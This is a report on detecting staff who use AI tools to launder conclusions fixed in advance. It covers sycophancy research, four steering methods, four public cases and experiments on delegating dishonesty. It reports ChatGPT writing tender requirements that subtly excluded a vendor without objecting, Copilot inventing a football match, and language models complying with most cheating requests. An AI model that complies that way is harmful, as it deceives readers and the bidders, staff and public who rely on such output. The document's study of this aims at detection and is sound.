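# Detecting operators who steer AI tools to predetermined conclusions

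## What it means to launder a conclusion through an AI tool

Many organisations now give their staff AI tools that read documents, compare options and write up the result. Laundering a conclusion means using such a tool to make a conclusion chosen beforehand look like the result of neutral analysis. One older form of the practice is the commissioned report whose findings the client settled in advance. The organisation that provides the tool faces the practical problem of noticing when someone uses it this way.

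In a hypothetical case, a manager wants to dismiss an analyst and needs a poor annual review on file. The manager pastes a year of notes into the company's AI assistant and asks for an objective review. The draft praises the analyst's client work, mentions two late reports and ends with "meets expectations". The manager asks for more weight on reliability, but the rating doesn't change. The manager then deletes three emails from grateful clients, opens a new conversation, pastes in the remaining notes and asks for an objective review "covering the pattern of missed deadlines". This time the rating is "below expectations", though every sentence in the review may be true. The manager copies the text into the review form, adds that the company's assistant prepared it from the record, and sends it to the personnel department.

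Three elements make this laundering. The manager fixed the conclusion before the analysis began, got it by steering, and presented the result as neutral analysis. Steering means shaping instructions, inputs or settings so that the model gives the wanted answer. Selective reporting, which means running the tool several times and keeping only the result that suits, would also meet the second element. If any element is missing, it isn't laundering. A manager who hoped for a bad rating, asked a fair question about the full record and got a bad rating did not steer the model. Somebody who rewrites a prompt six times because the first five answers were muddled is doing ordinary work, provided any clear answer would have been acceptable. A text headed "The case for dismissal" doesn't mislead readers, because the heading tells them it argues for one side.

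*Prompt-Hacking* (Kosch and Feger, 2025) describes a closely related practice in scientific research. It starts from p-hacking, where researchers adjust their data or statistics until a result counts as significant. The counterpart for AI tools is "PARKing" (Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes), which means changing the prompt until the output fits a hypothesis the researcher already held. This is an opinion paper with no measurements, and its definition of prompt-hacking includes adjustments that researchers make without noticing. Laundering is narrower in that it requires a conclusion fixed in advance and a reader whom the operator misleads, but it also includes cases where the operator leaves the prompt alone and tampers with the inputs or the final text.

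### The people and the records

The *operator* is the person using the tool, here the manager. (AI companies often use the word differently. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's statement of how its Claude models should behave, uses it mostly for businesses that build products on the model.) The *deployer* is the organisation that provides the tool to its staff and answers for what they do with it. The *vendor* makes the model. The *reader* is whoever relies on the output, perhaps a personnel officer, a board or a court, and usually knows least about how it was produced. An employer normally wants to know if a manager is rigging reviews, but a company that pays for a favourable report about itself may prefer not to know, and detection by the deployer does little good in that case.

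A *prompt* is the text an operator gives the model, including any attached documents. A *prompt log* is the stored record of what an operator typed, what the model answered, and when. A *session* is one connected series of prompts and answers on one task. Logs can show what the operator wanted with unusual clarity. Swift (2026), in *AI prompts in discovery*, argues that a human expert can take a hint about what the client wants, whereas a chatbot has to be told in writing, as when an engineer working for 3M asked ChatGPT to show that the company was "0% at fault" for an explosion. But a log does not cover a personal account, a conversation in the corridor, or anything the operator does to the text after copying it out. It also doesn't normally include the covering email in which the operator calls the result objective, so a deployer cannot establish laundering from the log alone, even with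 every word typed into the assistant.

### Why the model tends to agree

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard stages of its training. Developers first train the model to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection. Then they train it on selected examples of instructions and good responses, and then on pairs of answers where people preferred one answer to the other. The output is usually somewhat random, so the same prompt can give different answers on different runs.

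*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to side with the user's stated or implied view when the evidence does not support it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) reserves the word for "inappropriate agreement", meaning that the model validates a claim when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim et al., 2026) reports a survey of 106 experts, of whom 94.3% considered sycophancy a significant problem. The experts differed considerably over which behaviours qualify, but they broadly agreed that slanting the framing in favour of a user's position does. That form matters most for laundering, because a report that omits counter-evidence without saying so looks more neutral than one that flatters the user.

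The usual explanation for sycophancy, which *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) develops, is that people reward answers that match their own premises, so training on their preferences teaches the model to agree. Recent measurements trace much of the sycophancy to earlier stages of training. Yang and colleagues tested three small open models at each stage and found that their sycophancy scores before any preference training were already at least 92% of their scores after it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the preference data directly and found only a weak preference for validation, often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

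*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) separates two behaviours. Deference to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B", appeared in every model tested after only the first stage of training. Dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent at that stage but appeared in every model with later training. Yang and colleagues often saw first-stage models drop answers too, possibly because many of their objections included arguments and citations, while Yao and colleagues also used a bare "I don't think that's right". The distinction is useful to a deployer because it matches two things an operator can do, which are to state the wanted answer at the outset or to keep objecting until the model produces it.

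Sycophancy also means that Swift is only half right about hints. Ye and colleagues list leading questions among the signals that can shift a model's answer, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found, across 14 models, that placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. An assistant that stores a manager's past complaints about an analyst might therefore be biased against the analyst even when nothing in that day's prompt explains it. Still, models often resist this pressure. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic reports sycophantic behaviour in 9% of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance, though that setting is far from workplace analysis. An operator who meets resistance has to push harder or find a way around the model, and both tend to leave more evidence.

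### Four routes to the wanted answer

An operator can use leading instructions to get the conclusion they want. They may write it into the request, or steer the model more mildly by asking why the analyst is underperforming when it isn't yet clear that they are, picking the one criterion on which the analyst does badly, or telling the model to act as a severe reviewer. A log of typed messages records the exact wording and time of each prompt, but it can miss instructions kept in saved settings or standing instructions. An outright demand for a verdict is easy to recognise, but "Give more weight to reliability" could come from a manager with an agenda or from one whose team depends on punctual reports.

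**Shaped or omitted inputs.** An operator can steer the result through the inputs even when the prompt is neutral. The manager who deletes the three client emails may then ask for a balanced review of the attached notes, and the model cannot detect what is missing. The log may hold the file the operator supplied, but somebody has to compare it with the fuller record the organisation keeps elsewhere to see what was changed or left out. If no fuller record exists, there may be no way to detect the manipulation.

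**Repeated runs with selective reporting.** Because answers vary from run to run, an operator can ask a fair question about a complete file many times and keep the harshest reply. Suppose the model rates the analyst "below expectations" in one of every ten independent runs, on average. The chance of at least one such rating is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, in ten attempts and about 88% in twenty. Each session looks fair on its own, so only a log that keeps all the runs, including the discarded ones, and links them to the same task will show the selection. Kosch and Feger therefore treat silence about the number and history of unsuccessful prompts as a serious omission. Swift expects operators to learn to ask for five framings in a single request and pick one, which leaves no record of what they were after.

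One way to launder a conclusion is to keep the AI tool's analysis and change its verdict. If the operator asks the tool to make the change ("keep the text, make the overall rating below expectations"), the request is in the log. If the operator makes it in a word processor, the log contains only the tool's original analysis and verdict, and the change can be found by comparing that output with the document the reader received. Sometimes the mismatch is clear from the document alone, as when a failing grade follows four paragraphs of moderate praise.

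Operators can combine these methods, as the manager in the example did by using both leading instructions and a file with material removed. A deployer who searches only the prompts will mostly catch careless operators, because detecting the other methods also requires the input files, the abandoned runs or the final document.

### Error, bias and advocacy

A skewed analysis can be an accident, as when somebody attaches the wrong quarter's figures or forgets a folder. Accidents are also hard to tell from misconduct in federally funded US health research. The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 93.103 Research misconduct* (2020) counts "changing or omitting data or results" as falsification when it makes the research record inaccurate, but excludes honest error. The Office of Research Integrity (2025), which handles such cases, warns that apparent misconduct may be honest error, and notes that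 researchers under investigation sometimes offer that explanation. The direction of the errors helps a little in telling the two apart. Accidents should hurt the operator's preferred conclusion about as often as they help it, so three omissions that all favor it deserve more attention than one. People also tend to correct honest mistakes when somebody points them out.

Unconscious confirmation bias is harder to separate from laundering because it also favors a particular conclusion. A manager who sincerely believes that the analyst is unreliable will ask about missed deadlines without any sense of rigging the question, and will stop asking once the answer sounds right. A sycophantic model makes this worse. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes experiments in which participants trusted agreeable models more and rated them as less biased, so the biased operator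 may be convinced that the model was neutral. The operator's prompts could be identical to a launderer's. The visible difference, if there is one, is in how the operator treats contrary results. Deleting the client emails after an unwelcome draft, for example, is hard to do innocently. In both cases, the reader gets a review that does not support its rating. The difference matters when the deployer decides what to do about the operator, because treating every leading question as fraud would mean accusing many people who needed a better template.

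Advocacy is legitimate when it is open. Lawyers, negotiators and salespeople routinely ask for one-sided drafts. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, asks for an objective point of view by default but has the model generally argue any side on request. One of its examples is an argument for limiting city buildings to three storeys. Anthropic reasons that a persuasive essay written on request is not a lie, because the operator and the model both know that it does not directly express the model's own view. That reasoning does not cover a reader who later receives the essay under the title "Independent assessment". The vendor can do little at that point. OpenAI says that misuse such as spam and scams is hard to address through model behaviour because it concerns how people use content after the model has generated it.

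Courts have long made this distinction for human experts. The English rules published by the Ministry of Justice require experts to give objective, unbiased opinions and forbid them to act as advocates. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Guidance for the instruction of experts in civil claims* (2014) adds a test of independence, which is whether the expert would express the same opinion if another party gave the same instructions. The test needs adjusting for an AI tool, because the instructions are one way the operator's preference gets in. A better test is whether a colleague with no stake in the outcome would get the same verdict by writing a fresh request about the full record.

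### Why the task decides

Home appraisal offers the closest legal parallel, since lenders and brokers often want a particular figure. *§ 1026.42 Valuation independence*, a rule from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), bars attempts to influence an appraiser to report a minimum or maximum value, and bars anyone but the appraiser from materially altering the valuation. It expressly permits asking the appraiser to consider further appropriate information, explain the conclusion or correct errors, as well as ordering several valuations in order to select "the most reliable". Nearly every way of laundering a conclusion therefore looks, from outside, like something the rule allows. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1026.42*, separates the two by purpose, treating a request as improper if it aims to have the value rest on something other than the appraiser's independent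 judgment. The rule does not cover estimates that come solely from an automated system, so it is more a model for a deployer's policy than a source of legal duties about AI tools.

Purpose is not in the prompt. The task often gives it away, as these invented requests show.

| Request | Ordinary in | Worth a question in |
|---|---|---|
| "List everything that went wrong" | a lessons-learned meeting | a performance review that claims to be balanced |
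| "Make the strongest case for supplier B" | preparation for a debate among buyers | the scored comparison of bids |
| "Give me five versions and I'll choose" | advertising copy | a valuation or risk rating |
| "Change the rating to low" | updating a form after the risk committee's decision | the assessment on which the committee will decide |

Anthropic recommends that its models imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message with different intentions, and choose the response that works best across all of them. Most of the thousand who might send the request about supplier B are probably harmless, and a model that sees only the words has to treat them all alike. A deployer can also find out that this operator was assigned to score the bids, that the policy called for an impartial comparison, and that the text went to the purchasing committee described as one. Those facts are usually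 in assignment records, forms and email, so somebody has to connect them with the log before a search through prompts can separate the buyer preparing for a debate from the one rigging a tender.

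## Documented cases and how they came to light

Of four public cases, a software tender in Bellingham, Washington, closely fits the definition of laundering. The other three involve US humanities grants, an English police force and the city government of Kingsland, Georgia, and they mix laundering with open politics, bias or carelessness.

### The Bellingham tender

KNKX's *Bellingham staffer asked ChatGPT to 'exclude' vendor from city contract*, a joint investigation with the public broadcaster Cascade PBS, reconstructs the case from a city employee's ChatGPT conversations. In January 2025 Bellingham, a city of 97,000 people near the Canadian border, put the staffer in charge of replacing the software that handles more than 400,000 utility bill payments a year. The staffer asked other cities what they used and arranged demonstrations by five vendors for colleagues from finance, IT and public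 works. VertexOne and Origin SmartCity emerged as the two contenders. After a second round of demonstrations in late February, the staffer told a colleague that VertexOne "was by far everyone's strong preference" on technology.

Washington law generally requires a competitive tender for such a purchase, and the staffer tried to avoid one. In a draft email to the city's purchasing manager, the staffer complained that a tender would only mean "jumping through hoops", then had ChatGPT make the line "a little more respectful of the process". The staffer also asked whether Bellingham could piggyback on a contract that the city of Kent was negotiating with VertexOne. The purchasing manager refused. So before the tender opened, at least one official outside the project knew from ordinary correspondence which product the project manager wanted.

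On 13 March the staffer gave ChatGPT an old Bellingham request for proposals and had it draft a new one in the same style. For the requirements matrix, a checklist that every bidder had to complete, the staffer then asked for requirements that would "favor VertexOne over Origin Smart City". ChatGPT supplied five, and two went into the final matrix word for word. One was for fully managed, cloud-native hosting, and the other was for a long-term support roadmap with at least ten years of financial viability. Any city buying billing software might want both. ChatGPT explained only in the chat that they would hurt Origin because the company seemed to focus on connected devices and newer "smart city" technology.

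The staffer then asked what VertexOne did that Origin did not, and requested a requirement for the type of server that VertexOne used. Because ChatGPT had mentioned earlier that part of Origin's platform ran on third-party software, the staffer asked for a rule against products built on top of another platform, then wrote "tailor this requirement to exclude origin smart city without explicitly saying so". ChatGPT produced a rule against relying on outside platforms that dictate a product's architecture, data control or main functions. It said this version "subtly excludes Origin SmartCity" and offered further refinements. That text also went into the matrix verbatim. ChatGPT never objected or asked why a government employee wanted such a clause, so the log contains no failed attempts or rephrased requests, and the evidence is the plain wording of a few prompts.

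The finished matrix had 350 requirements, of which at least 16, or just under 5%, matched ChatGPT's text exactly. The public records don't show whether the chatbot influenced any of the others. When the documents were ready, the staffer used another ChatGPT draft to email the selection committee, asking for "essential feedback rather than minor revisions" because of the tight timeline. The city then kept the tender open for 13 days, the legal minimum.

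Thirteen companies applied. The staffer who had written the requirements also sat on the committee that scored the bids, an overlap that separation of duties is meant to prevent. Every committee member gave VertexOne full marks in every category except cost. VertexOne finished with 275 points to Origin's 190, although its estimated five-year cost was $2.5 million, compared with $1.45 million for Origin. Several other bids were under $1 million. The mayor, Kim Lund, approved the contract on 17 June.

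Nobody can tell from the records whether the prompts changed the result, as KNKX acknowledges. The exclusionary clause did not exclude Origin, which came second. Origin was much cheaper, so VertexOne's 85-point lead presumably came from categories other than price. The slanted requirements could have affected those scores, but so could a preference that the departments already held after the demonstrations. VertexOne might well have won a fair contest, but the procedure was still unfair because the other twelve companies prepared bids for a competition that the person running it regarded as a formality.

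The case has all three elements of laundering. The staffer had settled on VertexOne, used leading instructions to get requirements from ChatGPT that suited it, and issued them as the neutral terms of a public tender. However, the appearance of neutrality came from the procurement process. ChatGPT supplied wording that let the preference pass through that process, but nobody asked bidders or colleagues to trust an AI's judgement. In NWPB's *Unpacked*, a radio interview, the reporter Nate Sanford said that no evidence suggested a financial motive, and that the staffer appeared to believe research had already identified the best vendor. Checks for unexplained wealth or ties to suppliers would have missed a person like this.

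Sanford found these messages by chance among thousands of pages he received after asking for general examples of government employees using ChatGPT. The city opened an investigation shortly after the two broadcasters asked for comment in December 2025, about nine months after the prompts and six after the mayor approved the contract. Lund called the allegations very serious but said there was "more context than what's available at face value". The city expected to finish the investigation in early 2026. At the time of the original story, it had not found the employee responsible for any wrongdoing. Cascade PBS's later follow-up, *Stories on city employees’ AI use in WA leads to impact nationwide*, mentions the investigation but gives no outcome.

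### The humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research, museums and other cultural work. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body the Trump administration had set up that year, made the decisions. They wanted to end grants connected with "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), among other subjects. To find them, they gave ChatGPT short descriptions of the projects and asked it whether each one related "at all" to DEI and to explain its answer briefly.

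The prompt did not define DEI, and the words "at all" set a very low bar. For example, a hypothetical project to catalogue the letters of women mill workers relates to diversity in some sense, so a model would be correct to answer yes. NEH staff had also reviewed the grants, with far more knowledge of them, but DOGE set their assessments aside. According to SDNY Blog, which covers the federal court in Manhattan, Judge McMahon ruled that there had been no "meaningful review of whether that rationale made sense".

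Grant recipients and their allies sued, and the lawsuit revealed how the officials had used ChatGPT. In the part of the case most relevant to laundering, the government argued that if anybody had sorted the grants by viewpoint, ChatGPT had, and that the tool was only an "intermediary step". McMahon rejected this argument in May 2026, finding that the classifications were the government's own and ChatGPT was its "chosen instrument", because DOGE had picked the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. The court held that the terminations violated the First Amendment, which bars the government from penalising viewpoints, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them.

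Only part of this is laundering. The officials were open about wanting to end DEI grants, and choosing a hostile criterion is different from fixing the answer for each grant in advance. A reader who knew the criterion would not have mistaken the exercise for a neutral assessment of scholarly merit. The individual "DEI rationales" are closer to laundering, because each one looked like a finding about a particular project but was a quick answer to a loaded question about a cursory description. The later attempt in court to shift responsibility to the model was closer still.

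McMahon did not need to decide whether anyone had meant to deceive. The ruling concerns who is responsible for a classification, and its constitutional part binds governments, not private employers. But the reasoning is useful to a deployer writing its own policy, since the three facts McMahon relied on (who chose the tool, who wrote the prompt and who defined the test) are usually easier to establish than an operator's intent.

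### The match that never took place

The third case falls between bias and intent. In October 2025 a safety advisory group in Birmingham, England, decided to bar supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match at Aston Villa the following month. The group relied heavily on West Midlands Police, whose risk report cited trouble at an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

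When MPs on the House of Commons Home Affairs Committee questioned the force about its evidence, Craig Guildford, then the chief constable, told them that the force did not use AI and that the error had come from a Google search. In January 2026 he corrected this in writing, explaining that the error had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The denial matters as much for detection as the error does, because the head of the organisation apparently had not known that his staff were using the tool for this kind of work. If so, nobody was in a position to check how they used it.

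The police inspectorate reviewed the affair and found that confirmation bias had led the force to look for evidence to support the ban it wanted instead of following the evidence. In its report, the force had overstated the threat that Maccabi's supporters posed and understated the threat to them. The home secretary, Shabana Mahmood, said she had lost confidence in Guildford, who retired that month.

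On these facts, the force had a preferred conclusion and presented a one-sided case for it as a risk assessment. There is no evidence here that anyone steered Copilot. The invented match is the most embarrassing error in the file, but it is weak evidence of intent, because someone padding the evidence would be unlikely to choose a fixture that any football supporter could look up. It seems more likely that an officer accepted the answer without checking it because it fitted the case for a ban. The other errors are more informative because they tended to favour the ban, which makes simple accident less likely but fits sincere bias as well as a deliberate plan.

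Asking Copilot to "list Maccabi Tel Aviv's recent matches in England" would point to carelessness, while asking it to "find examples of disorder that support a ban" would show an officer gathering material for one side. An officer who sincerely thought the ban was right could still have made the second request, so how officers treated evidence against the ban would reveal more. The distinction mattered little to the safety advisory group at the time, since it received a distorted picture either way.

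### Kingsland's ordinances

The largest set of prompts comes from Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people. The reporter Steven Hsieh obtained them from Lee Spell, who has been the city manager since 2014. Spell's export held 1,974 conversations with ChatGPT, the earliest from November 2023 and the latest from September 2026. Hsieh's article for the AI news site Transformer, *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026), describes how Spell used the chatbot to write local law.

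Spell had heard talk of a data centre coming to Kingsland, which had no building standards for data centres. On 23 December 2025, Spell pasted rules proposed in another Georgia county into ChatGPT and typed "Rewrite this as a new ordinance for the City of Kingsland, Georgia". ChatGPT produced a draft in under a minute, and it wrote and edited most of the final text, including the standards for water and noise. One council member praised the work and admitted to not knowing who had put it together. The council then passed the ordinance 3–0 in March.

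Kingsland's ordinance restricted large data centres to light and heavy industrial zones, but Raw Story's *'Reword this without sound like we broke the law'* (2026) notes that the city's code has no heavy industrial district. A careful reader could have caught this flaw. The ordinance also let the city manager waive a requirement for closed-loop cooling, which limits water use. The city had held no public hearing, although Georgia law requires one before zoning decisions. Eleven days after the vote, a businessman applied to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres.

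Spell learned of the missing hearing in April, at a meeting with Emily Floore of St. Marys Riverkeeper, an environmental group. Later that day, while working on a follow-up email to Floore, Spell asked ChatGPT to "reword this without sound like we broke the law". In early May the city issued a public notice with the manager's apology for an "unintentional procedural oversight" and a proposal to suspend the ordinance for 90 days (News4JAX, *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules*, 2026). The businessman withdrew the application that month, after the commander of a nearby naval base urged the city to wait. The council eventually rescinded the ordinance (Downing, *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, 2026).

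Other sessions show the same habits. Raw Story reports that during work on an ordinance to prevent backflow into the water supply, ChatGPT offered to turn a draft into a full text, add a fee schedule and write a staff guide, and Spell accepted every offer. Two weeks later the city adopted the result with hardly any changes. Its water superintendent afterwards told Hsieh that the $25 customer fee, which the text made annual, should have been a one-time charge. AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026) adds that an anti-discrimination policy came from a single prompt and passed four days later with only the contact details changed.

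Spell says that people review every ordinance, and that the city will use ChatGPT's output as written if it needs no editing. Spell told Transformer that the tool takes over grunt work and leaves more time for construction projects in the field, which is plausible for a small administration where the manager often does the work of a lawyer, a grant writer and a press officer. Spell also maintains that the data centre ordinance may not have needed a hearing.

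The AI Governance Institute treats sessions of three minutes or less as evidence that the claimed review fails in practice. This is weak evidence because a chat log doesn't record how long anyone spent reading the text after it was generated. The nonexistent zoning district and the wrong fee are better evidence, because any review that took place missed errors that people who knew the city's code or its water system could identify.

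Most of this is careless use. Spell wanted workable rules quickly and accepted what the model produced. The drafting prompts don't show Spell pushing the model toward a hidden conclusion, and an ordinance doesn't claim to be a neutral analysis. The council didn't know that ChatGPT had written the text, but failing to disclose that is a different fault from rigging its conclusions. The power to waive the cooling rule would look worse if Spell had asked for it to help a particular developer, but the published accounts don't suggest this.

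The request to reword the email is harder to classify. Spell told the model what impression to avoid, but the email was Spell's own message to a critic, who had every reason to read it as one side's account. Somebody who honestly believed that no hearing was required would also avoid wording that sounds like a confession, and the city publicly acknowledged the procedural problem within weeks. So the prompt shows concern for appearances, and perhaps an attempt to mislead Floore, but not laundering in the sense used here. It also shows that alarming language is a poor guide to seriousness. Almost any keyword search would flag "broke the law", while several of the Bellingham prompts, such as the question about what VertexOne does that Origin does not, read like ordinary market research.

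### How each case surfaced

No deployer's own monitoring caught any of the four. People outside the organisation exposed each one, by different means and with different evidence.

| Case | Who brought it out | What gave it away | Who inside could have objected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellingham | reporters using a public records request | the prompts | the purchasing manager and the scoring committee |
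| Humanities grants | plaintiffs in a lawsuit | the prompt and the officials' account of it | agency staff, whom DOGE overrode |
| West Midlands | members of Parliament and other outside critics | a match that never took place | anyone who checked the fixture |
| Kingsland | an environmental group, then a reporter | a missing hearing, then the prompts | the council, which did not know who wrote the text |

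False or defective content can be found without seeing a prompt. The invented match was in the police report, and anyone could find the faults in Kingsland's ordinance by comparing it with the city's code and the hearing rules. Bellingham's official documents contained nothing comparable. Andrew Hamilton, a lawyer who specialises in procurement fraud, told KNKX that people who slant requirements often make them so technical that outsiders can't spot the bias, and that such cases usually surface through a whistleblower. Sanford told NWPB that this one probably could not have been detected without public records. That is true of outsiders, but the city had the purchasing manager's correspondence and could have compared the matrix with the staffer's chats if it had kept them and had a reason to look.

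Nobody needs to suspect misconduct before filing a records request, but requests are slow and depend on the cooperation of the people under scrutiny. OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that some of the released logs end with staff asking ChatGPT how to export their history, which suggests that employees were collecting their own records and could have left conversations out. Cities also redacted some chats, such as those about an active police investigation. The released logs included much that had nothing to do with misconduct, such as staff asking for help with applications for other jobs, so this kind of disclosure can make staff less candid with AI tools.

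Transformer reports that Hsieh's more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments produced only one complete history. Some governments refused on grounds of legal privilege, many were still searching, and a handful sent screenshots of a few sessions. The complete history came from a free account that Spell controlled, so Kingsland might have had no copy if Spell had declined to provide it or had deleted it.

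A lawsuit can compel answers, and a judge can then decide who was responsible, but someone first has to know that they have been harmed. The humanities scholars knew that they had lost their grants, whereas Origin SmartCity knew only that it had come second in a tender, which often happens to bidders in fair tenders too.

The operators' rank also matters. Others could have supervised Bellingham's staffer, but Spell ran the city's administration, and the DOGE officials had what McMahon called "decisive authority" over the grants. Monitoring is unlikely to stop an operator of either rank if it reports to that operator or to someone who wants the same result. In those cases, the realistic checks are a council, a court or the press.

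### The cases nobody sees

Four discoveries by outsiders don't show that internal monitoring fails. An employer that catches a manager rigging a review will usually treat it as a personnel matter and publish nothing, so the public would rarely learn of such successes. Also, none of the accounts describes a deployer that was looking for this kind of steering and missed it.

The cases also can't be used to estimate how common laundering is. Sanford found one clear example in thousands of pages, but the page count doesn't show how many sessions there were, and most of those sessions were for work, such as speeches or social media posts, that involved no supposedly impartial decision. An estimate would require the number of tenders, valuations and reviews in which staff used the tool, and nobody has that figure. Sanford could also find only what was visible in the text. An operator who left out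 documents when uploading a file, or ran a fair prompt twenty times and kept one answer, would have left nothing as easy to spot as "without explicitly saying so".

Selection probably distorts the sample in other ways. Officials who hand over everything, as Spell did, may have less to hide than those who refuse. Reporters also have good reason to publish the most striking exchanges. According to Cascade PBS, researchers at Stanford plan to file hundreds of records requests at the state, federal and international levels and assemble the chat logs for study. The collection could show how often officials make requests like the one in Bellingham, at least among governments that respond.

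Public records laws generally don't cover private employers, so a bank's valuations, a company's performance reviews or a consultant's supposedly independent report come to light only if someone sues, a regulator demands the files or an insider talks. Lawsuits sometimes expose prompts that ask for a particular conclusion, as with the 3M engineer who asked ChatGPT for a finding of no fault. But an analyst who receives a rigged review may not know there is a prompt to ask for.

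## Experiments on people: who uses a machine as cover, and who believes it

The public cases record what a few operators typed, but not whether they would have behaved better without a machine. An experiment can test that by randomly assigning people to do a task themselves or hand it to a machine. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) ran 13 such experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*.

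### The die-roll task

Participants watched the same ten die rolls on a screen and earned a bonus of one cent per point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, and a report of ten sixes earned 60. In the first study, 597 American adults either reported the rolls themselves or left the reporting to a simple program, which they instructed in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Honest participants |
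|---|---|---|
| Self-report | entered each roll | about 95% |
| Rule | told the program which number to report for each face of the die | about 75% |
| Training examples | picked an honest, a partly inflated or an all-sixes dataset | about 50% |
| Goal | set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

In a second study, participants could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first study.

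To cheat by rule, a participant had to enter an instruction such as "if the die shows two, report six", in effect writing down the lie. With the dial, the participant could ask for more profit and let the program decide which rolls to misreport. Köbis and colleagues argue that many people pass up profitable lies because they don't want to look dishonest to themselves or others, and that setting a vague goal lets them cheat without looking that way. A manager who would never type "rate the analyst below expectations whatever the notes say" might type "make sure the review reflects how serious our concerns are".

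I̶t is tempting to read the last row as saying that 85% of people cheat when given a vague enough instruction.

The dial had seven settings, though, and only one counted as honest. Someone who set it at random would have counted as a cheat six times out of seven, or 86% of the time, which is close to the 85% observed. Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern in the reported totals, but careless settings would raise those too. Some participants may also have taken the middle of the dial for a sensible compromise. The ranking of the methods is plausible, but the 85% is a poor estimate of how many people set out to cheat.

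The third study is closer to using an office AI assistant, because its 390 participants wrote instructions in their own words, once for a chatbot and once for a human agent. By their own account, about 25% of the instructions asked for cheating, roughly the rate with explicit rules and far below the rate with the dial. There was no clear evidence that they asked the chatbot to cheat more often than they asked the human. In a later experiment on tax, participants wanted the machine to declare 82.9% of their income on average and the human 85.0%, a small but real difference. Typing freely to a machine therefore doesn't seem to encourage cheating the way the dial did, perhaps because writing even a vague sentence makes people think about what they're asking for.

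Some of the instructions were very vague. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) quotes a participant who told the agent to do what it thought right, then added that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". A search for demands or forbidden words would miss this. Köbis and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the instructions, and it labelled 26% dishonest. Human raters labelled 40% dishonest, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. The raters may have been too suspicious, or the writers may have understated what they wanted. Anyone reviewing a prompt log faces the same uncertainty, and the operators with the most to hide may have written the mildest prompts.

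### Human agents often refuse

Köbis and colleagues then recruited 975 people to carry out the instructions and paid them extra for matching what the writer wanted. These people still complied with only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. Four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3) complied with about 95% of such requests in the die-roll task and about 60% in the tax task, where undeclared income reduced a donation to the Red Cross. These models are all much older than the ones staff use now, so the size of the gap may have changed.

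Warnings to the models had limited effect. In the die-roll task, three of the four models still mostly complied after a general reminder about fairness, and the same was true of a hidden system instruction that prohibited misreporting. Appending the prohibition to the participant's own request worked best. For a performance review, the equivalent would be a line after every prompt forbidding the model to change a rating without new evidence, and somebody would have to write such a line for each kind of task.

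The refusals matter for detection because a manager who wanted a rigged review used to need either the time to write it or a subordinate willing to help, and a subordinate could refuse and tell others about the request. An AI assistant removes that potential witness, but Köbis and colleagues point out that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. Whether the manager is harder to catch depends on whether anyone keeps and reads the log.

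Operators can also choose their agent. In a supplementary study, participants who saw agents' past reports preferred dishonest agents, and they were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest human. In a workplace, an operator could similarly try several AI tools and settle on the most compliant one, and a reviewer who read only one tool's log would not see this.

Other research on dishonesty towards machines has had mixed results. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites work by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person, and dishonest people preferred the machine. In the paper's own experiment, a game in which a group must contribute enough to avoid a shared loss, delegation made people more cooperative. Delegation can evidently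 improve or worsen behaviour, depending on the task and what the participant has to specify.

### Following advice that fits

An operator doesn't need to steer the model if accepting the answers they like and overriding the rest is enough. *Selective adherence* is the tendency to follow algorithmic advice when it matches what one already believes. It differs from *automation bias*, which is following a machine even when other evidence contradicts it.

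Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested both in the Netherlands by showing participants predictions of teachers' performance. *Michael is better than Mehmet* (Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, 2024) reports that they found no general automation bias, but that participants were more likely to follow a negative prediction about a teacher from a negatively stereotyped minority. Participants did so to a similar degree when the prediction came from a human expert, so the effect was not specific to machines. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the design with civil servants shortly after a national scandal over a discriminatory benefits algorithm, and did not find the selective pattern.

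Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *‘Just like I thought’*, gave 124 Dutch police officers a mock AI system that recommended where to intercept fleeing suspects. Officers trusted a recommendation more when it fitted their professional judgement, but only by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. Selten and colleagues overstate this when they conclude at one point that officers trust only advice that confirms what they thought, since even recommendations that went against officers' judgement scored close to five. It is also often reasonable to trust advice more when it agrees with one's training. Adding an explanation made no significant difference.

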